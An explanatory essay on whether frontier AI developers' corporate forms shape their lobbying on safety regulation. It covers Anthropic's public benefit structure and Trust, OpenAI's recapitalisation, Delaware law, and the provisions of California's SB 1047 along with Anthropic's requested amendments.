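# AI Developers' Lobbying on Safety Regulation and Their Corporate Form

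## The developers, their legal forms and the vocabulary of lobbying

AI safety regulation requires the companies that train the most capable general AI models to guard against severe harm from those models, such as help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. Laws usually call these companies frontier developers and define them by their revenue and the computing power they use in training. A typical bill would require a developer to publish a safety plan, test its models against that plan, report serious incidents to a public authority and not stop employees from reporting dangers. Lawmakers in California, New York, Washington and Brussels worked on such rules between 2023 and 2026. The companies the rules would cover wrote to the lawmakers, hired lobbyists and, from 2025, put money into election campaigns.

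Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are legally unusual because each has written a purpose besides profit into its charter and given a body other than the ordinary shareholders power over the board. Google (including its laboratory DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, the main French developer, have not. xAI, Elon Musk's company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, started with a mission in its charter but later dropped it. Do the companies legally bound to a mission ask lawmakers for different safety rules, or for much the same rules described differently?

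Developers' corporate structures change, so a lobbying letter from August 2024 has to be compared with the company's structure at that time. OpenAI has had three legal forms since 2015, and Anthropic's outside trustees went from choosing no directors in 2023 to choosing most of them in 2026.

### Companies with a mission in their charter

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. It can raise capital, pay dividends and list its shares like any other company. Anthropic is a PBC under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, gives the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced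 AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

The public benefit corporation form does little by itself to make directors act on the mission. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the law lets directors weigh the public interest but that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them, so the pressure on directors still comes from investors.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect part of its board. When Anthropic closed a funding round in 2023, it created a class of stock, Class T, and issued it to the Trust. The stock carries almost no claim on profits but gives the Trust the right to elect and remove a certain number of directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who designed and drafted the arrangement, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this number was to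 rise from one director in five to two and then three, depending on time and the money Anthropic raised. Their account is informed but hardly detached. Anthropic picked the first five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.

The phase-in took until 2026. The Trust appointed its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later. It had therefore appointed one director when Anthropic wrote its letters on SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill, and two when the company endorsed the successor bill, SB 53, in September 2025. Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees made up a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April 2026. Most of Anthropic's lobbying record predates that majority,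 so it cannot show whether the Trust's control of the board changes the company's lobbying.

Outsiders have doubted that the Trust has much power. A sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this provision a failsafe, and it becomes harder to use as the Trust's role grows. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suggested that the agreement behind the Trust, which was not public at the time, might have left the trustees with no real power. The Trust has since filled a majority of the board seats, which counts against the strongest version of that suspicion. It is harder to tell from outside whether directors appointed by the Trust behave differently from those appointed by investors.

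The October 2026 prospectus then added a second centre of power. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through a joint company, a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The Trust's share of the board at listing was four of seven seats, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and the employees, who have their own voting class for certain special matters, can together overrule the Trust. He thought the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing carried by KSL, the founders' share lapses once most of them have left, and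 the board then splits into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers.

Some ordinary technology companies have similar arrangements. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, likened Anthropic's to the structures that keep those two men in charge of their firms. This similarity makes it hard to isolate the effect of a mission. If Anthropic lobbies differently from Meta, either its founders' convictions or its charter could explain the difference.

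Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the biggest public offering on record according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Anthropic took nearly all of its positions on safety bills while it was still private, so pressure from public shareholders cannot explain them, though the prospect of a listing might have influenced the later ones.

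OpenAI took longer to reach a similar legal form. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit, an organisation without owners. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped what investors could earn, with any returns above the cap going to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board governed the business throughout. Nonprofit control, in this sense, means that a charity's directors decide who runs a company, whoever else has invested in it.

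OpenAI then proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, examined the plan for about a year. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge and that the capped-profit company would become a public benefit corporation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the state's conditions on 27 October 2025, and the next day board chair Taylor announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the change was complete.

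OpenAI's nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and its business is OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace any of them at any time. This is formally a stronger power than that of Anthropic's Trust, which elects only a majority of Anthropic's directors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), citing the Delaware attorney general's statement, reported that the Foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a new product.

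Two features weaken the Foundation's oversight of the Group. At the recapitalisation, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the Group's board, so most of the people overseeing the company were also running it (OpenAI agreed to move a second director off the Group's board within a year). The Foundation also owned 26% of the Group, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time, and had a right to more shares if the price rose far enough. This gives it a financial reason to oppose costly regulation, even if it means to spend the money on curing diseases. Anthropic's trustees have no such interest. Weissman, a critic quoted in the Inquirer, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

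OpenAI has not listed its shares. In June, Dina reported that the company was weighing a delay to its IPO (*OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, 2026). By 1 December, it had moved the offering to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes (*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

xAI is the case where a careless reader is most likely to get the status wrong. Musk founded it in March 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's counterpart of the PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025, from Nevada filings, that the company had dropped the status by May 2024. Few people seem to have noticed: OpenAI's announcement of May 2025 still named xAI as a fellow PBC. When Musk came out publicly for SB 1047 in August 2024, then, he already ran an ordinary corporation, and his support is no evidence for the effect of a mission in a charter. xAI merged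 with Musk's social network X in March 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX bought the combined firm in February 2026. SpaceX itself went public that June, raising $75 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) noted.

### The ordinary corporations, and a dated table

An ordinary corporation has no legal commitment to a purpose besides profit, whatever its executives say in public. But ordinary corporations differ in who controls them. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, in the same way. Founders with this much control can accept or fight a costly rule without much fear of other shareholders. Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling shareholder.

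Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind has lobbied as part of Google ever since, and no separate legal structure reflects its founders' well-known worries about advanced AI.

| Developer | Dates | Legal form | Who chooses the directors | Status |
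|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 to May 2024 | Delaware PBC; Trust from 2023 | Stockholders; the Trust has yet to appoint anyone | Mission-bound |
| Anthropic | May 2024 to April 2026 | Delaware PBC with Trust | Stockholders, with a minority from the Trust | Mission-bound |
| Anthropic | Since April 2026 | Delaware PBC with Trust; on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | The Trust chooses a majority; since the listing, founders have 50.1% of the votes for the rest | Mission-bound |
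| OpenAI | 2015 to 2019 | Nonprofit | The nonprofit's own board | Mission-bound |
| OpenAI | 2019 to 28 October 2025 | Capped-profit company under the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | Mission-bound |
| OpenAI | Since 28 October 2025 | Delaware PBC under the OpenAI Foundation; unlisted on 1 December 2026 | The Foundation | Mission-bound |
| xAI | March 2023 to May 2024 | Nevada benefit corporation | Shareholders, with Musk in control | Mission-bound |
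| xAI | May 2024 to February 2026 | Ordinary company; merged with X in March 2025 | Shareholders, with Musk in control | Ordinary |
| xAI | Since February 2026 | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 | Shareholders, with Musk in control | Ordinary |
| Google, with DeepMind | 2023 to 2026 | Subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed corporation | Shareholders, with Page and Brin in control | Ordinary |
| Meta | 2023 to 2026 | Listed corporation | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg in control | Ordinary |
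| Microsoft | 2023 to 2026 | Listed corporation | Shareholders | Ordinary |
| Amazon | 2023 to 2026 | Listed corporation | Shareholders | Ordinary |
| Mistral | 2023 to 2026 | Private French company | Founders and investors | Ordinary |

Three of the ordinary corporations also own large stakes in the two mission-bound developers. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring, slightly more than the Foundation did, and Fortune (2025) valued Microsoft's stake at around $135 billion. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. Much of the stock held by such strategic partners is non-voting, however. An ordinary corporation that lobbies against a safety bill may be protecting its investment in a mission-bound developer as well as its own models.

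### How a company can influence a law

A company can start lobbying before a bill exists by talking to the legislator who will draft it. That conversation leaves little trace, but more of the lobbying becomes visible once the bill reaches a committee.

In California an organisation can then file a registered position on the bill: "support", "oppose", "support if amended" or "oppose unless amended". Committee staff print these positions in their public analysis of the bill. A company can demand the same amendments under either conditional position, but if it files "oppose unless amended", it counts as an opponent of the bill until the bill's author accepts them. Many companies file nothing, which may mean that they are indifferent or that they are unwilling to oppose in public a bill they hope others will kill.

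A company can explain its position on a bill in a letter to the bill's author or to the governor. The letter is usually the best evidence an outsider can get, because it is dated and shows which clauses the company wanted to keep or cut. A company can also explain its position in testimony at a hearing, where legislators can ask questions.

Companies also act through trade associations, which lobby for a whole industry and are funded by members' dues. An association can oppose a bill in harsher terms than a member would be willing to sign. Its position is weak evidence of any single member's view, because members disagree and the association may not have consulted all of them.

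Paid lobbyists, either employees or outside firms, meet legislators and officials on a company's behalf. American federal law requires companies that spend more than a small threshold on lobbying to report every quarter how much they spent, which subjects and bills they lobbied on, and which chambers or agencies they contacted. Companies do not have to disclose which side they took or how much they spent on each bill. Amazon and Microsoft also lobby on taxes, cloud contracts and competition law, so a large total shows that a company had access and resources, but very little about what it wanted from an AI safety bill.

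Election spending influences legislation more slowly than lobbying, by helping to decide who will vote on the next bill. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Its advertisements for or against a candidate are independent expenditures, meaning spending in which no campaign was involved. It must name its donors to the Federal Election Commission.

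A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that can lobby and do some election work without naming its donors, as long as election work is not its main activity. It can also give money to a super PAC, whose filing then names the group but not the people or companies behind it. AI developers, their executives and their investors have used both kinds of group, so the public record of who paid for what has gaps.

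### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Many of the disputes since 2025 have been more about who should regulate AI than about what the rules should contain. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. In the United States, it happens when the two conflict or when Congress bars states from regulating a subject at all.

Suppose a state requires developers to report a serious AI incident within three days, and Congress later passes a law that gives them fifteen. If the federal law is a floor, stricter state laws stand, and developers in that state still have three days. If it is a ceiling, it overrides the state's deadline, and developers everywhere have fifteen days. Congress might instead pass a moratorium, which would bar states from making or enforcing AI laws for a fixed period. With a moratorium and no federal reporting rule, developers would have no deadline.

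A company that says it favours a national standard could mean different things. A lenient federal ceiling would loosen the rules for a developer facing a strict state law, while a federal floor would add duties in every state that has none. A company's wording on preemption is often a better guide to its position than its general endorsement of regulation.

### The decisions in order

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The US Senate struck a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill on 1 July 2025. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published its voluntary Code of Practice, which providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for those providers began to apply on 2 August. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. President Trump signed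 an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, the state's frontier safety law, later that month. Federal proposals followed during 2026, and the congressional elections took place on 3 November 2026.

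## Why legal form might, or might not, change what a company lobbies for

A mission in a company's charter can justify either supporting or opposing a safety bill. Directors may support mandatory tests because they fear that an untested model could kill people, or they may oppose a rule that would slow their company down because they think the world is safer with their own careful company in the lead. So a legal form will change what a company lobbies for only if it gives someone both a reason to push for safety rules and the power to make the company do so.

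### What the law asks of directors

Sections 362 and 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter require PBC directors to balance profit, the interests of affected people and the mission. The statute does not specify how much weight each should get, and it does not mention lobbying. Two boards could therefore both meet this duty while disagreeing about an incident-reporting rule, with one supporting it as a low-cost way to protect the public and the other opposing it as too expensive for the protection it offers.

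Few people can enforce that duty. Under section 365, the mission creates no duty to the people it is supposed to benefit, so a member of the public who fears a dangerous model cannot use the mission to sue Anthropic's directors for lobbying against a safety rule. Stockholders can sue, but section 367 requires that they together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore lowered the threshold from 2% of the shares, worth $30 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation, to $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offering price.

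Such a suit would probably fail anyway. The statute protects any decision that is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so a founder with billions at stake can still vote on whether to fight an expensive bill. Reasonable people disagree about most AI bills, so this protection would probably cover any registered position.

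Delaware created the PBC in 2013, and *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a commentary by the law firm Weil, calls the case law on directors' duties scarce. An important ruling came on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, had run short of cash, and a committee of independent directors approved a deal that let two lenders raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee should have found a deal worth more to them. In an ordinary corporation, directors who sell control must seek the highest value reasonably available for stockholders. The court held that PBC directors have no such duty and dismissed the case, as Greco and Guarnera (2026), two Delaware lawyers, explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*.

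The ruling protects a board that gives up money for its mission but does not require any board to do so. It also restates the rule for ordinary corporations, whose directors must aim at long-term value for stockholders and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. These directors still have wide discretion. Microsoft's, for example, could support a safety bill because a disaster would turn customers against AI, or because following one clear rule would cost less than following fifty. The two duties lead to different results when a bill would cost a developer money and bring no return, because a PBC's board may support that bill openly while an ordinary board would have to find a business reason.

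Under section 366, PBCs must also report to stockholders on their mission at least every two years. The report must state the board's objectives and its standards for measuring progress, and assess the company's progress against them. But the report need not cover lobbying, and the company can keep it from the public unless its charter or bylaws provide otherwise.

### Who chooses the directors, and who works for them

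The power to choose directors gives more influence over a company than the power to sue them. Anthropic's Trust and the OpenAI Foundation can appoint people who take the mission seriously, and those directors can replace a chief executive whose lobbying they dislike. But this is a slow way to change a company's position on a bill, because letters to legislators usually come from policy staff well below the board and may go out within days of an amendment.

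OpenAI's directors are bound by a rule stricter than anything in the Delaware statute. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General requires them to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Delaware secured the same commitment, according to Delaware News (2025). If lobbying on a safety bill counts as a safety issue, the board is not allowed to oppose the bill on the grounds that it would be expensive.

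Nobody outside the company can tell whether lobbying counts as a "safety and security" matter. The memorandum does not mention lobbying, and Not For Private Gain (2026), an update by two advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, says OpenAI has not publicly explained what it takes the term to cover. Even if the term covers lobbying, the directors could oppose a bill if they concluded it would harm the mission. The rule also dates from October 2025, too late to explain anything OpenAI did about SB 1047 or SB 53.

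The Foundation seems poorly equipped to supervise lobbying. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has staff of its own to oversee the business. Its safety committee has used its power over products. Zico Kolter, the chair, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. Even the groups did not include lobbying among the eight matters they said OpenAI's first public report on its mission should cover.

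The restructuring may have influenced OpenAI's lobbying for reasons that had little to do with its mission. The company needed California's attorney general not to object to its plans, and he was still reviewing them when the legislature passed SB 53. A company in that position has a reason to avoid a public fight with the state, whatever its directors think of the bill.

A company's mission also affects who applies to work there. People who worry about advanced AI may prefer an employer whose charter addresses that concern, and they can protest or leave if it lobbies against safety rules. As long as skilled researchers are hard to replace, this pressure could be stronger than any legal duty. But it does not depend on having a mission in the charter, since DeepMind's staff work for an ordinary corporation and its founders were well known for the same worries.

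### Limits on a charity's lobbying

Tax law restricts the OpenAI Foundation's political activity much more than that of OpenAI's business. Charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may lobby only if lobbying is not a substantial part of their activities, and they may not take part in election campaigns at all. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, by a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service (Chung 2025), explains these limits. The law gives no figure for "substantial", but courts have accepted lobbying that took between 5% and 20% of a charity's spending.

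A charity that wants more certainty can instead choose a numerical limit, which rises with its spending but stops at $1 million a year, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. The OpenAI Foundation said in March 2026 that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Under the numerical limit, it could spend a tenth of one percent of that on lobbying and would owe a 25% tax on anything above that amount. Private foundations, which draw their money from a few sources, cannot choose the numerical limit and generally pay a 20% tax on whatever they spend on lobbying. *Not For Private Gain* implies that the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, since it contrasts the Foundation's spending with what a private foundation would have to pay out.

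Some useful political work does not count as lobbying. A charity may publish nonpartisan research or testify when a legislature formally asks it to. Chung notes that its directors may also campaign for candidates in a private capacity, as long as the charity does not support their campaigning.

None of these limits applies to OpenAI Group, a business that can lobby as freely as Google. Tax law therefore leaves most of OpenAI's political work to the part of the organisation with outside investors. The Foundation's money may still earn goodwill in Washington. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their businesses. Not For Private Gain objected that the Foundation should not become a government affairs arm for the company.

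### Other reasons to support or oppose a bill

Since no law obliges a mission-bound developer to support any bill, one that does so may have motives other than its mission. The economist George Stigler gave the classic grounds for this suspicion in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that any industry with enough political power will try to control the entry of new firms. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also expected industries to use the law against substitutes for their products. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways.

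Stigler "overclaims", according to a critique published in ProMarket fifty years later, and his theory fits some AI proposals better than others. Requiring every developer to hold a licence would keep out newcomers, but a bill that binds only the largest developers exempts the start-ups that incumbents might want to exclude. Such a bill could still help incumbents if a growing rival's costs jumped when it crossed the threshold, because regulation can slow new firms' growth as well as block their entry. Stigler's data also offer a more ordinary explanation for the exemptions, which is that small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8%.

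Campaigners and companies may want the same rule for different reasons. Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* described how Baptists supported laws that closed bars on Sundays for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal liquor when bars were closed. Yandle had reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s and was surprised to find that some companies feared losing rules that cost them money. He later concluded that social regulation lasts when both kinds of supporter demand it, according to the Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers and Baptists*. The theory does not require anyone to lie, so a mission-bound developer might be both a Baptist and a bootlegger if its directors sincerely want a rule that also helps its sales.

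A company can also gain from a costly rule if the rule hurts its competitors more, which economists call raising rivals' costs. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would take 0.02% of revenue from a developer that brings in $50 billion, but 20% from one that brings in $50 million. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts a similar point that the economist Sam Peltzman made about drug approval and the American banking rules of 2010, that large, established firms handle such costs far better than small ones.

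If one developer already publishes a safety plan and tests its models, a bill that requires every developer to do so will mostly burden its rivals, which can include very large companies. This is the most serious commercial explanation for Anthropic's support of safety rules, and critics have accused the company of seeking regulatory capture.

Scholars use the term "capture" more broadly than the accusation suggests. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the term. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a definition that covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention. On that definition, a company can capture policy by blocking a bill as well as by writing one. The 2026 article argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most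 of the resources, and officials depend on those companies for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the same danger as a reason not to have a central AI regulator, and adds that capture need not involve corruption.

Research on AI companies' influence has covered both directions. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which examines public comments to regulators, cites Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande's *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), on regulatory capture in AI governance. It also cites Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), on the use of "AI safety" against regulatory oversight. In that case, talk of safety helps companies avoid binding rules, which is nearly the reverse of Stigler's worry.

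A developer's business model may matter more than its legal form. Some developers, including Meta and Mistral, have released many open-weight models, publishing the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can download and run them. The developer cannot recall such a model or stop people from removing its safeguards. A bill that makes developers responsible for what others do with a model, or requires them to be able to shut it down, directly threatens this practice. A company that sells access to closed models has less to lose from such a bill and may gain from it, because free models compete with its paid ones.

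A company's lobbying may also reflect its founders' sincere beliefs rather than its charter. Researchers have a rare chance to separate the two at xAI, because Musk stayed in control after the company dropped its benefit status. They can't do so at Anthropic, where the same people chose the mission, wrote it into the charter and directed the lobbying.

Investors usually want lower costs and fewer delays. If they influence lobbying, a company should become less supportive of regulation as it raises more money or prepares to list its shares.

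### What each explanation predicts

Three kinds of proposal help distinguish these explanations: bills that bind only the largest developers, bills that burden open-weight models, and federal preemption of state laws without a federal standard to replace them.

| Explanation | Bill binding only the largest developers | Bill burdening open-weight models | Preemption with no federal standard |
|---|---|---|---|
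| Mission in the charter | Mission-bound developers support it; ordinary corporations oppose it or stay silent | Mission-bound developers support it if they think open release dangerous | Mission-bound developers oppose it; ordinary corporations support it |
| Incumbents seeking regulation (Stigler) | Large developers oppose it, unless the threshold holds back growing rivals | Developers of closed models support it | Incumbents oppose it if state laws keep newcomers out; otherwise they support it |
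| Bootleggers and Baptists | Safety campaigners support it, along with any developer that gains | Campaigners and developers of closed models support it | Campaigners oppose it, along with any developer that gains from state laws |
| Raising rivals' costs | Developers that already comply support it; the rest oppose it | Developers of closed models support it | Developers that already comply with state laws oppose it |
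| Open-weight business | Little reaction if the bill leaves released models alone | Open-weight developers oppose it strongly | Open-weight developers support it |
| Founders' convictions | Each company follows its founders, whatever its charter | Each company follows its founders | Each company follows its founders |
| Investor pressure | All large developers oppose it, especially before a share offering | Open-weight developers oppose it; the rest do not mind | All developers support it |

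These are tendencies, and several of them can conflict on a single bill. The rows for a mission and for raising rivals' costs are the hardest to tell apart, because both predict that a company with strict voluntary safety practices will support a bill that requires them of everyone and will oppose preemption. Their predictions differ when a bill would make the company do something new and expensive.

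### Four tests of substance

Two companies differ in substance if they take opposite sides on the same version of a bill. The version matters because a letter from June may concern clauses that the bill's author deletes in August. The requested amendments matter too. Two companies that want the same clauses removed differ mostly in tone, even if one files in support and the other in opposition.

A position is also more informative if the company takes it before the outcome is settled. Supporting a bill is risky while a committee might still weaken it or a governor might veto it. Once the bill is certain to become law, a company can endorse it for good publicity without affecting the outcome. Opposing a bill that has already failed can carry just as little risk.

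A lobbying position is better evidence of a mission if it could hurt the company. Support for a duty that a developer already performs voluntarily is weak evidence, although a law would at least stop it from quietly dropping the practice later. Support for outside audits it has never had, or for penalties that could fall on its own products, is better evidence. A position can also hurt a company politically, by angering officials whose contracts or export decisions it needs. This test best distinguishes a mission from an attempt to raise rivals' costs, and it requires comparing the bill with what each company was already doing at the time.

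Finally, a company's private lobbying and political spending should match its public position. A company that endorses a bill while its trade association fights it, or while its executives pay to defeat the bill's author, has at best a divided position. This test is the hardest to apply because lobbying and donor disclosures have gaps, so a company can pass on the public record and still have worked against the bill in private.

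## Public positions on California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill angered big technology companies, start-up founders and investors more than any of the dozens of other AI bills California legislators proposed that year, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Most of the main developers took a position before the outcome was decided, and Anthropic and OpenAI wrote about the same version on the same day.

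### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) imposed duties on developers only for models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The state's Government Operations Agency would reset the computing thresholds every year from 2027, while the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

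The duties concerned "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. Developers were not responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

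Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, so a company that had released its weights did not have to shut down copies on other people's computers. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would use, and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to follow the protocol, publish a version without trade secrets or dangerous details, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

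Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. Most of these duties required "reasonable care", the standard courts use in ordinary negligence cases.

From January 2026, the bill would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted audit report. It would have required a senior executive to sign an annual statement of compliance and the company to report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that ran large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

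The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. A developer owed a civil penalty for a safety violation only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, or an injunction to stop a violation before anyone was hurt.

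Finally, the bill would have expanded protections for whistleblowers. Existing California law mostly protected employees who reported illegal acts. SB 1047 would also have protected those who told the attorney general or the labor commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. He believed SB 1047 would either have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

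### The August amendments and the veto

The bill was stricter before August. It would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office to issue guidance and review developers' certifications. It would also have required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, let the state seek large penalties from them even if no harm had occurred, and made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's testing.

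The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill in mid-August. By the final votes, legislators had removed the proposed division from the bill, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", dropped the perjury provision and limited penalties for safety violations to cases of harm or imminent threat. The amended bill gave some of the division's powers to the Government Operations Agency and required a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's regulations on which models the bill covered. In one stricter change, the final text required outside audits from 2026 instead of 2028, the date proposed in an analysis by the Assembly's privacy committee.

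The Senate approved the earlier version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the final version by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved it a day later by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection, explained in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was to a threshold based on cost and computing power. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large model that did something trivial would face the same strict standards as one that made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

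Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. He wanted safety protocols and enforceable penalties, but based on more evidence about what AI systems could do. He also objected that the bill left out small models, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had complained about. Taken literally, his objection implied a law that covered more companies, including some of the start-ups whose founders had campaigned for a veto.

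### Anthropic's conditions

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Appropriations Committee, taking the position "support if amended". The company said it did not support the bill as it stood. It promised to support the bill if legislators made all of its amendments, and said it might or might not do so if they made only some.

Anthropic's main objection was to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe, so the state could easily require the wrong precautions. As evidence, it cited its experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for testing models and adding safeguards. The company's leaders had spent months drafting the policy, then found many ambiguities in it the first time they applied it to a product launch.

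Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Every developer of a model that cost more than $100 million would have to publish a safety protocol and tell the truth about following it, but would decide for itself what the protocol contained. If a catastrophe then happened partly because the protocol fell short of best practice, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that no court would blame a laptop's maker for an attack that a terrorist planned on it, because the maker could not have prevented the attack. Developers can train an AI model to refuse, so Anthropic thought they had a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them.

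| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the final text contained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement before harm only for failing to publish or follow a protocol, lying about it, or creating an imminent catastrophic risk | Penalties for safety violations only after harm or an imminent threat; injunctions for any violation | Largely met |
| Quality of the protocol to count in judging "reasonable care" | Included | Met |
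| No Frontier Model Division; the Government Operations Agency may raise the thresholds | No division; the agency updates the computing thresholds and writes rules for auditors | Partly met |
| No rule on uniform pricing of computing power and AI models | No such rule | Met |
| No mention of perjury | No mention | Met |
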